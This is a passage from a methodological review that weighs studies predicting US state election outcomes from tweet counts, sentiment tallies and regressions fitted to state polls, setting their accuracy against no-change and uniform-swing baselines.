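Other poll-based forecasts did well in the remaining elections. FiveThirtyEight called all 51 correctly in 2012 and 49 in 2020, when it wrongly favored Biden in Florida and North Carolina. In 2024 the last polling averages had Harris about a point ahead in Michigan and Wisconsin, with Pennsylvania and Nevada almost tied. Following those averages would have produced 47 to 49 correct calls, depending on the source.

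### The critics and the replies

Gayo-Avello (2012) complained in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* that he had found no paper that predicted a future result, only claims that a prediction could have been made. He also suspected that researchers rarely published their failures, which would make the successes look typical.

Some researchers have since met this objection. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) offered a forecast of that year's British election from tweets collected at least a month before the vote. Choy and colleagues say they uploaded their 2012 estimates before the final results and notified five independent observers. But their estimates came from two models. One came closer on the national vote and the other on the states, so the researchers could praise each for what it did best. Recording forecasts before the result helps much less if the forecaster can choose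 between them afterward.

That is one case of a wider problem, which is choosing the rules after the outcome is known. Metaxas and colleagues give an example from the Massachusetts Senate race of January 2010, which the Republican Scott Brown won with 51.9 percent against Martha Coakley's 47.1. In the six days before the election, Coakley led with 53.86 percent of the tweets that named only one candidate. Brown led with 53.25 percent in the whole collection, but a third of his mentions came in the ten hours after the election, when people were discussing his win.

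The choice of candidates can matter as much as the dates. Tumasjan and colleagues counted only parties with seats in the German parliament. Jungherr and colleagues showed that if every party had been included, the Pirate Party would have won the tweet count, though it received only 2 percent of the actual vote. Metaxas and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix before election day how they will collect and clean the data, which algorithm and settings they will use, and how they will interpret the output.

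Beating a proper baseline has been harder. Gayo-Avello proposed repeating the last election's vote shares, which gave an average error of 5.86 points for the states in his own 2008 study. Counting tweets gave an error of 15.87 points, and the word-list method 13.10. Tweets could still add information even if they don't beat the baseline on their own. *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* (2013) discusses a paper on House races by Rojas, Bollen and others, who called the relation between tweets and votes strong. By that paper's own figures, a typical difference in tweet share was associated with about 5,000 votes, roughly a tenth of the effect of incumbency. The demographic variables were not significant, so the tweets may have held some real information, but not enough to decide many races.

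Choy and colleagues accepted Gayo-Avello's baseline, and the better of their state models narrowly beat it, with an average error of 2.60 points. Uniform swing would have been more accurate than both, with an average error of about 1.8 points.

Critics also showed that the early tools could not reliably classify the sentiment of political tweets. Metaxas and colleagues labeled 2,259 tweets by hand and found that a word list matched their labels 36.85 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing among the three labels. The word list also rated 369 of 925 tweets from a smear campaign against Coakley as positive.

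O'Connor and colleagues expected their word list's mistakes to cancel out over many tweets. Gayo-Avello checked this against people who had announced their 2008 vote on Twitter. A similar word list was right 88.8 percent of the time when it assigned someone to Obama but only 17.7 percent of the time when it assigned someone to McCain, so the errors were too uneven to cancel. Better classifiers and language models have since addressed much of the complaint about word lists, but a forecaster still has to show that the new tool is about equally accurate for both candidates.

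The remaining objections concern who tweets. Metaxas and colleagues compare collecting political tweets to polling the crowd at a rally. Gayo-Avello found the ages of about 2,500 users in public records, and weighting by age reduced the word list's error to 11.61 points, still twice the baseline's. He thought demographic bias might be fixable, but self-selection (only some people choose to tweet about politics) might not be.

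Choy and colleagues reply that voting in America, like tweeting, is voluntary, so people who tweet about politics are likely to be the ones who vote. Even so, voters who tweet can prefer different candidates from voters who don't. They also argue that fake campaigns by two well-funded sides will cancel each other out. That would require both sides to be equally active and equally effective in every swing state, and they offer no evidence of this. Finally, they defend using tweets without locations on the grounds that few tweets are geotagged and most tweets about an American election come from Americans. Even if that is true, such tweets can only measure national opinion, so the differences between states must come from other data.

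### A checklist for published claims

1. Look for a dated, public list of all the calls from before election day. A paper written afterward describes a method that still needs a test.
2. Check that the search terms, dates, candidates and calling rule were also public by then, and that there was only one forecast. If there were several, judge them all.
3. Compare the number of right calls with the no-change score for the same year. In 2012, 49 was no achievement.
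4. Find the hit rate in swing states, using a list that someone drew up before the vote. If a study covers only some states, work out the baselines for those states.
5. Compare the average error with that of uniform swing, using a national estimate that was available at the time, and with that of the final polls. Make sure that all the errors are on the margin or all on the share.
6. Ask for the correlation with the change since the last election. A high correlation with the results themselves is nearly automatic.
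7. See how well the model does without the tweets. If it includes past votes or polls, only the improvement counts as evidence for Twitter.
8. Look for error rates in reading stance, separately for each candidate, and for a check of the placements against known home states.
9. Count elections, not states. One good year is one success, however many states it included.

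## Tallying favourable and unfavourable tweets in each state

The simplest way to predict each state's winner from located tweets is to count them. A researcher sorts each state's tweets by the candidate they mention, uses a program to label each one positive, negative or neutral, and compares the totals. The result depends only on the tweets, not on polls, census figures or past election results.

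### How the counting rule decides the winner

Researchers have compared the totals in several ways, and the choice of method can change the predicted winner. For example, a state might have 400 tweets about the Democrat (140 positive, 200 negative, 60 neutral) and 1,000 about the Republican (300 positive, 400 negative, 300 neutral).

| Rule | Democrat | Republican | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mentions | 400 | 1,000 | Republican |
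| Most positive tweets | 140 | 300 | Republican |
| Highest share of positive tweets | 35% | 30% | Democrat |
| Highest net score (positive share minus negative share) | −15 | −10 | Republican |
| Most positive tweets per negative tweet | 0.70 | 0.75 | Republican |
| Own positive tweets plus the opponent's negative ones | 540 | 500 | Democrat |

Counting mentions favours notorious candidates, because people also tweet about candidates they dislike. Counting positive tweets has much the same problem, since a candidate with far more tweets will usually have more positive ones too. Shares and ratios remove the effect of volume, but the last rule in the table reintroduces it, which matters for the 2020 results below.

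Scoring the tone of tweets does not clearly improve on plain counting. Caballero (2021), in *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter*, summarizes a meta-analysis by Skoric and colleagues of 74 studies that used social media to measure public opinion. Methods based on counts of mentions, likes and replies had an average R² of 0.605, so they accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the outcomes. Methods based on sentiment averaged 0.492, and methods combining the two averaged 0.621.

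### Why tone is not stance

Every rule in the table except the count of mentions treats a positive tweet as support and a negative one as opposition. A team at George Washington University tested that assumption for the PEORIA Project's *PEORIA Presidential Prediction Project* (2020), using tweets that the company Brandwatch had scored for tone. The team found that 83 percent of negative tweets expressed opposition to the candidate, but only 26 percent of positive tweets expressed support. Many of the other positive tweets may have taken no side, but a tally would count them all as support.

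These invented tweets show how tone and stance come apart:

| Tweet | Tone | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|
| "Furious at how reporters treat Harris" | Negative | Harris to win |
| "Great job, Trump, prices are up again" | Positive | Trump to lose |
| "Proud to be voting against Romney" | Positive | Romney to lose |
| "Biden wins the latest Ohio poll" | Positive | Unclear |

Real tweets are just as hard to classify. Hamling and Agrawal, in *Sentiment Analysis of Tweets to Gain Insights into the 2016 US Election*, found a tweet that sarcastically praised a "nice unbiased piece" about Trump by a journalist who opposed him. Another accused Clinton of being "above the law". None of those three words is negative by itself, so a program that adds up word scores misses the attack.

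People who label tweets by hand can also mistake a prediction that a candidate will win for support. When Jahanbakhsh and Moon labeled tweets to train their program, they marked a retweet saying that Obama was going to win as positive for Obama, but a Romney voter who expected Obama to win could have retweeted it.

Tweets that name both candidates are even harder to classify. Rizk, Rizk and colleagues (2020), in *War on “Fact Check”*, point out that one tweet can be negative for one candidate and positive for the other. They added markers to the text to tie its tone to a particular candidate, then graded the states from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, but gave no score for the result. Most tallies drop tweets that name both candidates. This avoids some errors but also discards direct comparisons, which are among the clearest statements of preference.

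### Obama against Romney in 2012

Jahanbakhsh and Moon collected 39 million tweets between September 29 and November 16, 2012, using search terms such as the names of the candidates and their running mates. About 32 million of the tweets came before election day, and 140,000 of those, or 0.43 percent, included coordinates.

To score tone they used a Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies word probabilities by Bayes' rule, just as a program does when it guesses a user's state from local words. Here it chooses among three labels: positive, negative and neutral. It learns the probabilities from tweets that people have already labeled:

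P(word | label) = (times the word appears under the label + 1) / (all words under the label + size of the vocabulary)

The added 1 prevents a word that never appeared under a label from reducing the whole product to zero. To handle negation, the program marked every word between "don't" and the next punctuation mark, so it counted "like" in "don't like" as a different word from "like" by itself.

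Jahanbakhsh and Moon trained the classifier on only 989 tweets. In the full data, negative tweets outnumbered positive ones by about eight to one. If the training set had a similar mix, the classifier had only about a hundred positive examples to learn from. Before training, they deleted all hashtags, although writers often use hashtags to show which side they support. They do not report how often the classifier agreed with human readers on new tweets.

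For each state they then computed two ratios. The positive ratio is the number of positive tweets about Obama divided by the number about Romney, and the negative ratio is the same ratio for negative tweets. They predicted an Obama win if the positive ratio was larger. This is equivalent to picking the candidate with more positive tweets per negative tweet, so it adjusts for people tweeting more about Obama. Some adjustment was necessary because Obama had more positive tweets than Romney in all ten places for which the paper prints figures, including Texas and Kentucky.

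Seven of the ten appear below, with the actual margins. In the fourth column, a number above 1 means a call for Obama.

| State | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Positive ÷ negative | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.22 | Obama | Obama by 23 |
| Georgia | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.19 | Obama | Romney by 8 |
| North Carolina | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.13 | Obama | Romney by 2 |
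| Texas | 1.49 | 1.56 | 0.96 | Romney | Romney by 16 |
| Florida | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.75 | Romney | Obama by 1 |
| Kentucky | 1.37 | 1.88 | 0.73 | Romney | Romney by 23 |
| Arizona | 1.14 | 3.43 | 0.33 | Romney | Romney by 9 |

Three of these calls are wrong, but the ranking of the states is more troubling. Georgia looks almost as Democratic as California, and Florida almost as Republican as Kentucky.

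The counts behind some of these numbers can be recovered. The paper gives Florida's ratios to six decimals, and only one realistic set of whole numbers fits both those ratios and the state's total of 8,480 tweets. Obama had 531 positive tweets to Romney's 474, and 4,468 negative ones to Romney's 3,007. The positive ratio (1.12) is smaller than the negative ratio (1.49), so the rule assigns Florida to Romney. In Georgia, Obama had 235 positive tweets to Romney's 126, and 2,109 negative ones to Romney's 1,351. The positive ratio (1.87) is larger than the negative ratio (1.56), so the rule assigns Georgia to Obama.

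The wrong forecast for Georgia could have been due to chance. Of the tweets about Obama there, 10.0 percent were positive, compared with 8.5 percent of those about Romney. That gap of 1.5 points has a 95 percent sampling error of about 1.9 points, even if every tweet came from a different person. Another 25 positive tweets about Romney would have reversed the forecast. In Florida, however, the percentage of positive tweets was 3.0 points higher for Romney than for Obama, with a sampling error of 1.4 points, so more tweets of the same kind would probably have produced the same wrong forecast.

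Jahanbakhsh and Moon report that they called 38 of 50 states correctly, or 76 percent. Their figures for each candidate don't quite match this. They count 23 correct calls among the 27 places Obama won, including the District of Columbia, and 15 among Romney's 24 states, which makes 38 of 51, or 75 percent. Predicting the same winner in each place as in 2008 would have given 49 correct calls out of 51.

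The paper attributes the poor result in Romney's states to Twitter having too many users in populous states and too few in much of the Midwest. But the rule compares the two candidates within each state, so a shortage of users in Nebraska makes that state's estimate noisier without pushing it toward Obama. More likely, the people who tweeted in those states differed from the people who voted there, or the classifier misclassified their tweets, but nothing in the paper distinguishes between these possibilities.

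The number of tweets is also small by Jahanbakhsh and Moon's own standard. They base their state predictions on 140,000 tweets, yet they dismiss an earlier negative finding by Gayo-Avello and others partly because they consider its 234,697 tweets too few.

### Clinton against Trump in 2016

Hamling and Agrawal published a predicted winner for every state, along with the underlying numbers. They collected tweets that named just one candidate in the week up to election day, and used profile locations to assign about 2.3 million of them to states. Their program added up word scores from a modified version of SentiWordNet, a public list of words rated for sentiment. Some phrases were enough to classify a tweet on their own. For example, any tweet containing "lock her up" counted as positive for Trump and negative for Clinton. They then compared the candidates' net scores in each state.

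The tweet tallies matched the 2016 result in 34 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC). They were right in 29 of the 30 states Trump won, but in only 5 of the 21 contests Clinton won. Predicting a Trump win everywhere would have been right in 30 contests, and predicting that each party would win where it had won in 2012 would have been right in 45.

The total doesn't show how far the net scores in some states were from the election results. Trump's largest lead in net score, 21.7 points, was in Hawaii, which Clinton won by 32 points. Clinton's largest lead was in Alaska, which Trump won by 15 points.

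Part of the tilt toward Trump may have come from the word list. Hamling and Agrawal made "investigation" negative and added "WikiLeaks" as a negative word. In the last week of the campaign, both words came up mainly in tweets about Clinton. A supporter's tweet complaining that the investigation of her emails was unfair would have counted against her. They also had to delete "trump" from the list, which scored it as a positive verb.

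The tally still picked the winner in all six states that changed party in 2016, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where most poll-based forecasts failed. It did so because it gave Trump nearly every state, so the method would have looked far more accurate than it was if Hamling and Agrawal had reported only those six.

The best-known success of 2016 is *Power of Predictive Analytics* (Srinivasan, Sangwan and colleagues, 2019), which correctly called 17 of 19 states, missing only Wisconsin and New Hampshire. It used about 25.7 million tweets from the last six weeks of the campaign and the NRC lexicon, a list of some 14,000 words that paid online workers on Mechanical Turk had linked to emotions and to positive or negative feeling. It predicted that the candidate with the higher net score would win the state. Nine poll-based forecasts and ratings got 15 of the same 19 right, by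 the paper's count. The no-change baseline gets 13.

That lead over the baseline is the largest of any tally here, but Srinivasan and colleagues chose the states. They began with 15 states, five Democratic, five Republican and five contested. They then bought tweets from Twitter for Pennsylvania, Michigan, Minnesota and New Hampshire, but don't say when. On the original 15 states, the tally was right in 14, the polls in 13 and the baseline in 11. The choice of states also affects how other methods compare with the baseline. Hamling and Agrawal's tally would have tied it at 13 correct on all 19 states, although it trails by 11 over the whole country.

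The predicted margins are harder to defend than the predicted winners. In *Analyses offer look into voters' minds* (2020), Sangwan, one of the team, highlighted Florida, where the tally had put Trump ahead by 1.58 points and he won by 1.20. But the same method put him 39 points ahead in Pennsylvania, which he won by 0.7, and only 4 points ahead in Wyoming, which he won by 46. The average error on the margin across the 19 states is 13.6 points. The predicted margins are differences in net scores, not vote shares, so the close match in Florida is a coincidence.

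*Election Bias* (2017), another study of the 2016 election, describes counting people instead of tweets. The program VADER scores the tone of each user's tweets about a candidate, the scores are added into one total for that candidate, and the user counts as a single vote in their state. This limits the weight of accounts that tweet often, but it still infers stance from tone. The collection also ran until November 10, two days after the vote.

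For *Location-Based Twitter Sentiment Analysis for Predicting the U.S. 2016 Presidential Election* (2018), Heredia, Prusa and Khoshgoftaar studied eleven swing states and ten safe ones. They collected about 3 million tweets from September 22 to election day and compared the number of tweets about each candidate with the amount of positive sentiment. Tweet volume was a poor guide to state opinion, while sentiment came closer to the polls in close swing states. However, the 2016 polls in several of those states pointed to the wrong winner, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the method was accurate.

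In *Location-based Sentiment Analyses and Visualization of Twitter Election Data*, Yaqub, Sharma and colleagues mapped sentiment toward Clinton and Trump by state and looked for similarities with public opinion there. Khan and colleagues cite the work as showing a strong match with the election. But so many states are safe for one party that a resemblance between the sentiment map and the election map is weak evidence that tweets can predict state results.

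### Biden against Trump in 2020

Khan and colleagues studied parties instead of candidates. From December 5, 2019, to November 30, 2020, they collected English-language tweets with the hashtags #Republican and #GOP, or #Democratic and #TheDemocrats. They used a state dictionary to assign users to states. For users without a location, they used VotLocaDetect, the rule that searches profiles and recent tweets for place names. They then scored the tweets' tone with VADER, which combines a list of rated words with rules for reading them in context.

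Their formula counts a tweet against one party as a vote for the other. The Democrats' share in a state is

(positive Democratic tweets + negative Republican tweets) / (all positive and negative tweets about either party)

Neutral tweets drop out. (As printed, the state version of the formula divides by its own numerator, so the answer would always be 100 percent. The national version has the denominator given here, which must be what they intended.)

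With VADER's scores, this formula predicted the winner correctly in 41 of 51 contests, or 80 percent. Assuming that every contest would go to the same party as in 2016 would have given the right winner in 46. Khan and colleagues put the average error in each party's share at nearly 9 points, or about 18 points in the margin. The largest errors were in places where one party wins easily, such as Wyoming, Idaho, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia.

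The formula helps explain those misses. Suppose that 40 percent of the tweets about each party are positive and 60 percent negative, and that the Republicans have 300 tweets and the Democrats 100. The Democrats' share is (40 + 180)/400 = 55 percent, even though the tone is the same for both parties. If 60 percent of the tweets were positive, their share would be 45 percent. So if the tone is the same for both and most tweets are negative, the party with fewer tweets gets the larger share. When positive and negative tweets are about equally common, each party's share is close to 50 percent whatever the volumes are, which is roughly right for the country as a whole but far off for Wyoming.

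Khan and colleagues estimate the Democrats' national share at 51.23 percent and say that they beat the polls. But the country divides so evenly that a formula that tends toward 50 percent will usually come close to the national vote. Guessing 50–50 would have missed the Democrats' share of the two-party vote by only about 2.3 points.

The choice of tweets raises further doubts. A tweet from December 2019 counts as much as one from the day before the election, although Biden did not become the presumptive nominee until April 2020. The state data also seem to include the four weeks after the vote. Khan and colleagues ended their national estimate on October 31 but mention no cutoff for the states. Tweets from those weeks include celebrations, complaints and accusations of fraud from people who already knew the result, so they cannot support a claim to have predicted it.

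### Choosing a rule after the vote

Khan and colleagues tried six ways of calling the states on the same tweets. Besides VADER they used two transformers, language models that read words in context. BERTweet had trained on 850 million tweets, and ElecBERT had further training on millions of labeled tweets about elections. They also tried three simpler rules from earlier studies. Knowing which states Biden won, one can work out the scores from the maps they describe:

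| Method | Resulting map | Right calls of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | Republican everywhere except New York | 26 |
| Number of positive tweets | Republican everywhere | 25 |
| Share of positive tweets | Democratic everywhere | 26 |
| Vote-share formula with BERTweet | Democratic everywhere | 26 |
| Vote-share formula with ElecBERT | Democratic everywhere | 26 |
| Vote-share formula with VADER | Mixed | 41 |

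Five of the six maps are useless as state forecasts, and the sixth is the paper's main result. Khan and colleagues say openly that they introduced the formula to correct the errors of the simpler rules, and that they kept VADER because the other two programs gave imprecise results. Both judgments required knowing who had won. A forecaster working in October 2020 would have had six maps and no obvious reason to trust the one from the least sophisticated of the three programs.

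BERTweet's failure probably has more to do with the formula than with how accurately it classifies tweets. Among users whose location was known, those using Republican hashtags outnumbered those using Democratic ones by more than four to one. If tweets divided the same way, a program that marked every tweet negative would give the Democrats 81 percent of the national vote. BERTweet gave them 78.5 percent. ElecBERT's results are odder. It predicted that the Democrats would win every state, yet gave them only 46 percent of the national vote, and the paper does not explain how both can be true.

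The formula would also have failed on the 2012 data. There were roughly eight negative tweets for each positive one, and negative tweets about Obama outnumbered those about Romney in every place listed, so the formula would have given California, New York and the District of Columbia to Romney. It would have corrected the calls in Georgia and North Carolina, so a researcher who looked only at close states might have preferred it.

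Trying several rules tends to raise the best score even when none of them works. A method that does no better than a coin toss in each of seven swing states has a 1 in 16 chance of getting at least six right. With six independent methods of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 32 percent. Three programs, four counting rules and three choices of dates make 36 combinations, which would raise the chance to 90 percent if they were independent. Real combinations share the same tweets, so their results are not fully independent, but the best score from many tries is still a poor guide to how that method will do next time.

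Applying an existing method to a new election is a better test. *A Data-Centric Approach to Understanding the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (Srinivasan and Paat, 2024) did this with the NRC lexicon and 1.5 million tweets from seven contested states. The method had called 17 of 19 states correctly in 2016, but in 2020 it called 4 of 7: Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina and Texas. The no-change baseline gets 3 right, and uniform swing, using the true national result, gets 5.

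Even this was not a strict repetition, because the article departed from its stated rule of giving a state to the candidate with the higher net score. Over the whole period, Trump led on that measure in Florida and Michigan, and Biden led in Pennsylvania. Srinivasan and Paat called all three the other way because of late movements in the scores. Following the rule would have made their Michigan call wrong but their Florida and Pennsylvania calls right. Their score of 4 out of 7 therefore depends on their reading of the charts as much as on the tweets.

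Srinivasan and Paat also published their state calls almost four years after the election. Sangwan wrote about the lab's 2020 work in November of that year. He said its analysis was a reason for caution about Biden's lead in the polls, but he named no winner in any state. He reported that Biden still had the better score in Pennsylvania at the end of October, though the gap was closing. Srinivasan and Paat write that Trump overtook Biden there in the final weeks.

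*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) goes further in using the election result. It describes each of 38 states by 30 measures of which users share which kinds of media, and relates these to the 2020 vote. Its map shows Democratic and Republican states in separate regions with the swing states in between, but it was drawn with supervised UMAP, which takes the states' outcomes as an input and arranges the points to reflect them. The study notes that 30 measures are a lot for 38 states. With so many, a model can fit past results closely by chance, and only another election could show whether the pattern holds.

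The PEORIA Project made its forecasts before the 2020 election. The GW Hatchet's *GSPM researchers using Twitter data to predict 2020 general election results* (2020) reported on the work that September, and the final forecast is dated November 2, the day before the vote. It covered twelve contested states and got ten right, missing Florida and North Carolina. The no-change baseline gets seven right. The project used a statistical model rather than a tally of favourable and unfavourable tweets. The model combined state polls, party identification, unemployment and the candidates' favourability with the number of tweets about the incumbent and the change in how many were negative. The Twitter measure was not statistically significant in the full model, and FiveThirtyEight, which did not use it, missed the same two states.

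The same caution applies to *A Hybrid Method of Sentiment Analysis and Machine Learning Algorithm* (2023), which reports 96 percent accuracy for 2020. The model combines the tone of located tweets with polling averages, census figures and economic data. If it covered all 51 contests, 96 percent would mean 49 correct calls, the same number FiveThirtyEight made.

### The tallies beside the baselines

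The table below leaves out models that include polls. The baselines cover the same states as each study, and uniform swing uses the true national result.

| Study | Election | Contests | Right calls | No change | Uniform swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahanbakhsh and Moon | 2012 | 51 | 38 | 49 | 50 |
| Hamling and Agrawal | 2016 | 51 | 34 | 45 | 46 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 2016 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
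| Khan and colleagues | 2020 | 51 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Srinivasan and Paat | 2020 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

All three tallies that cover the whole country did worse than copying the previous election's map, by 11, 11 and 5 states. Most of the extra errors were in states that nobody thought were in doubt. This would be expected if tone is only loosely related to stance. If a program fails to classify Hawaii as Democratic, there is no particular reason to expect it to be right about Wisconsin.

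The two tallies that beat the no-change baseline cover selected states, with a much larger share of close contests than the country as a whole. This selection is fair in itself, because forecasts are useful in close states. But the two tallies together make only 26 calls across two elections, and errors in close states tend to go in the same direction. Srinivasan and colleagues' 2016 result is best read as a single success for a method that found more goodwill toward Trump than the polls did, in a year when the polls underestimated him.

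### The 2024 election and the midterms

No one appears to have published a state-by-state tally of tweet sentiment for the 2024 presidential election or the November 2026 midterms. The price of data is a likely reason. At X's July 2026 rates, the 32 million tweets in the 2012 study would cost $160,000, and a buyer without an Enterprise contract would need eleven months to download them.

For 2024, some researchers simulated voters instead of counting tweets. *GA-S³* (2025) reports 86.7 percent accuracy in 15 battleground states for both its own simulation and an earlier one, ElectionSim. That equals 13 correct calls and two misses, but the paper's text mentions three misses. Its simulation gave Harris narrow leads in Pennsylvania and Michigan, both of which Trump won. Comparing these results with tweet tallies would mean little, because the language models behind such simulations were trained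 on a great deal of text about how each state usually votes.

Midterms could provide useful tests, since a Senate race is a statewide contest with a clear result. *Can Social Media Engagement Predict Election Results?* (2024) examines 830,796 tweets with hashtags about nine Senate races in 2014, 2016 and 2018. It reports that growth in the number and tone of tweets between September 1 and election day can predict the outcomes, and that bots played a negligible part. The method is meant to find when support for the two candidates begins to diverge, which a single total would not show. Nine races over three elections are too few to establish how often the method is right, and the 2026 races would have been a good chance to publish predictions before the results were known.

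## Fitting tweet text to state polls

Support can also be estimated by fitting tweet text to polls. The researcher takes states and days that have polls, counts how often people there used each word, and has a program find the combination of words that best reproduces the poll figures. The program can then estimate support from words alone, on days or in states without polls. Unlike tallying tweets, this method doesn't assume that a positive tweet means support, and nobody has to label tweets as positive or negative. A sarcastic use of "great" does no special harm, because a word counts toward a candidate only if it was more common where and when that candidate polled well.

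### From word counts to an estimate

The simplest model of this kind is a linear regression. For state *s* on day *t*,

estimated support(*s*,*t*) = *a* + *b*₁ × *f*₁(*s*,*t*) + *b*₂ × *f*₂(*s*,*t*) + …

where *f*₁ is how often the first word appears in that day's tweets from the state, and *b*₁ is the number of points that each unit of frequency adds to or subtracts from the estimate. The program chooses *a* and the weights *b* to fit the polls.

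The difficulty is that there are thousands of words and far fewer polls. With as many words as polls, ordinary regression can generally match every poll exactly, chance errors included, and the resulting weights are useless for the next poll. Regularization deals with this by adding a charge for every weight. In the lasso, a standard version, the program minimizes

Σ (poll − estimate)² + λ × Σ |*b*|

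If a word improves the fit too little to offset the penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero and the model drops it. Raising λ leaves fewer words in the model. The researcher usually chooses the λ that best predicts polls held back from the fitting.

### Beauchamp's test on the 2012 campaign

The leading study of this type is Beauchamp's (2017) *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*, the published version of the 2014 paper on sparse state polling. He used his own regularized linear method to fit about 1,200 state polls to more than 100 million political tweets from known states. O'Connell (2016), in *Want the most telling presidential polling data?*, an article for Beauchamp's university, puts the collection at about 120 million tweets from 24 swing states between September 1 and election day. That is an average of about 75,000 tweets per state per day,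 so chance variation in the frequency of common words should have been small. Polls were much scarcer, at no more than about 50 per state.

Beauchamp tested the model forward in time. In this kind of test, the researcher fits the weights on one stretch of the campaign, predicts polls from later days, then moves the window forward and repeats. Splitting the polls at random would make a much easier test, because the model could "predict" an Ohio poll of October 10 after being fitted to Ohio polls from October 9 and 11.

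According to the abstract of Beauchamp's 2014 version, the tweets tracked the polls across states and within states over time, and predicted short-term changes better than past polls alone. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that the Twitter measures track polls and "to some degree" predict them. O'Connell adds that the model could estimate the next day's polls before their release and that it worked best during and just after the debates. It picked up the surge toward Mitt Romney after the first debate and the later move away from him.

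O'Connell also reports that the model called all but two states correctly in the final election. Copying the 2008 map would have done at least as well, missing two states at most regardless of which states are counted, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. FiveThirtyEight, which relied largely on the polls that a model like this is meant to reproduce, missed none. If Beauchamp's method is useful, it is for tracking opinion between polls.

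Beauchamp used the most predictive words in the fitted model to identify the topics and events that accompanied shifts in opinion, and suggested that campaigns could use these words for strategy. That use calls for caution, because a word can accompany a shift without causing it. Regularization also tends to keep one of several words that rise and fall together and drop the rest, so a word missing from the final list may still be related to opinion.

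### Words that identify a state

A model can predict state polls well without measuring opinion. People in Massachusetts write "patriots" (the local football team) more than people in Oklahoma do, and they also vote more Democratic. A model that gives "patriots" a large positive weight when predicting Democratic support will get both states about right every week, even though mentions of the team have nothing to do with the campaign.

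The invented figures below show how this happens. "Forward" was Barack Obama's slogan in 2012, and the word counts are per 10,000 tweets.

| State and week | Obama in polls | "patriots" | "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1 | 60% | 30 | 8 |
| Massachusetts, 2 | 57% | 33 | 5 |
| Massachusetts, 3 | 59% | 31 | 7 |
| Oklahoma, 1 | 35% | 2 | 8 |
| Oklahoma, 2 | 32% | 5 | 5 |
| Oklahoma, 3 | 34% | 3 | 7 |

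Across all six rows, "patriots" has a correlation of 0.98 with Obama's support and "forward" only 0.10, so a program limited to one word would choose "patriots". But within each state, "forward" rises and falls exactly with support, while "patriots" moves in exactly the opposite direction.

Suppose that in week 4 Obama drops to 55 percent in Massachusetts, and the team has such a good week that "patriots" reaches 36. The regression fitted to the six rows estimates his support at 62.6 percent, up from 58.2 the week before. The estimate rises when his support has fallen, but the regression would still rank the two states correctly and predict both winners.

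The remedy is to subtract each state's own average from its polls and from its word counts before fitting:

poll(*s*,*t*) − average poll(*s*) = Σ *b* × [*f*(*s*,*t*) − average *f*(*s*)]

Subtracting each state's averages removes constant differences between states, so only words whose use changes with opinion within a state can receive a weight. The averages must be calculated from the fitting period alone, or information from the test days leaks into the fit.

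This is why Beauchamp's claim about change within states matters much more than his claim about differences between states. But a national swing can also produce change within a state. After a bad debate, a candidate may lose three points everywhere, and any word that people used more that week will appear to track opinion in all 24 states. Such a word measures the national swing, which national polls already show. To show that *located* tweets add something, a researcher should also subtract each day's average across states and check whether the words still predict which states moved more than others. Beauchamp's best results came around the debates, when, as he told O'Connell, shared public events "synchronized" people. I expect a good part of the tracking at those times to reflect the national swing.

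Subtracting state averages also makes it harder to forecast support in states with no polls. These states have no average to add back, so a model of change can estimate that Obama fell two points in Wyoming but not his level of support there. The forecaster could start from Wyoming's last election result, which would be the no-change baseline with an adjustment from tweets. Otherwise, the level has to be estimated from differences in language between states, where team names and accents distort the estimates.

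### Limits of a model trained on polls

The model is fitted to polls rather than votes, so it reproduces the polls' errors. The final 2016 averages that Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer list mostly leaned toward Clinton. A model that matched those averages exactly would have made the same five wrong calls, and collecting more tweets would not have corrected them.

Chance error in the polls is less of a problem, because fitting to hundreds of polls averages much of it out, but it does make the model hard to evaluate. If true support in a state varies over the autumn with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each poll has a standard error of 1.6 points, more than half of the variance in the polls is noise. Even a model that estimated true support perfectly every day would have a correlation of only about 0.68 with the polls, so a modest correlation within states doesn't necessarily mean the model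 has failed.

Gayo-Avello draws a related distinction between matching opinion polls and predicting elections. Matching polls shows a correlation between two series of numbers, and a model can do it more or less accurately and so be more or less useful. An election is a single event that a forecaster calls correctly or doesn't, so matching polls well doesn't show that a model can predict elections.

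In states without polls, nobody can check the estimates before the vote. A researcher can test the model by leaving out one polled state, fitting the model on the other 23 and estimating support in the one left out. But pollsters concentrate on competitive states, and a model that accurately estimates support in Ohio from data on Iowa and Wisconsin may still fail in Utah or Hawaii, where the electorate and the tweets are different.

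### Has anyone repeated the test?

No one appears to have published a repeat of Beauchamp's state-level test on a later election. His data and code are public (*Twitter Text Predicts State Polls* lists 16 files of R code and two datasets), so others can rerun the 2012 analysis. Repeating the test on a new election would require new tweets, and 120 million of them would cost $600,000 at X's July 2026 price.

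The closest comparable test is national. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (Bovet, Morone and Makse, 2016) used tweets about Clinton and Trump to predict the *New York Times* polling average seven days ahead. It smoothed its Twitter measure over nine days and compared the forecast with two made from polls alone. One, a comparison taken from Beauchamp, was a straight line through the last three weeks of polls. The other was a constant, the average of the polls in the training period. The Twitter forecast had a root-mean-square error 66 percent lower than the straight line's and 52 percent lower than the constant's. It stayed this accurate for more than two months without refitting, and captured reversals that the straight line missed.

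If the Twitter error is 34 percent of the straight line's and 48 percent of the constant's, the straight line's error was about 1.4 times the constant's, so extending a recent trend in the polls was less accurate than assuming no trend. If the same was true in 2012, being "better than past polls" was a fairly easy test for Beauchamp's model, and a recent polling average would have been a harder one. A polling average also lags behind opinion because it includes interviews from earlier days, and some of the seven days' warning may come from that delay.

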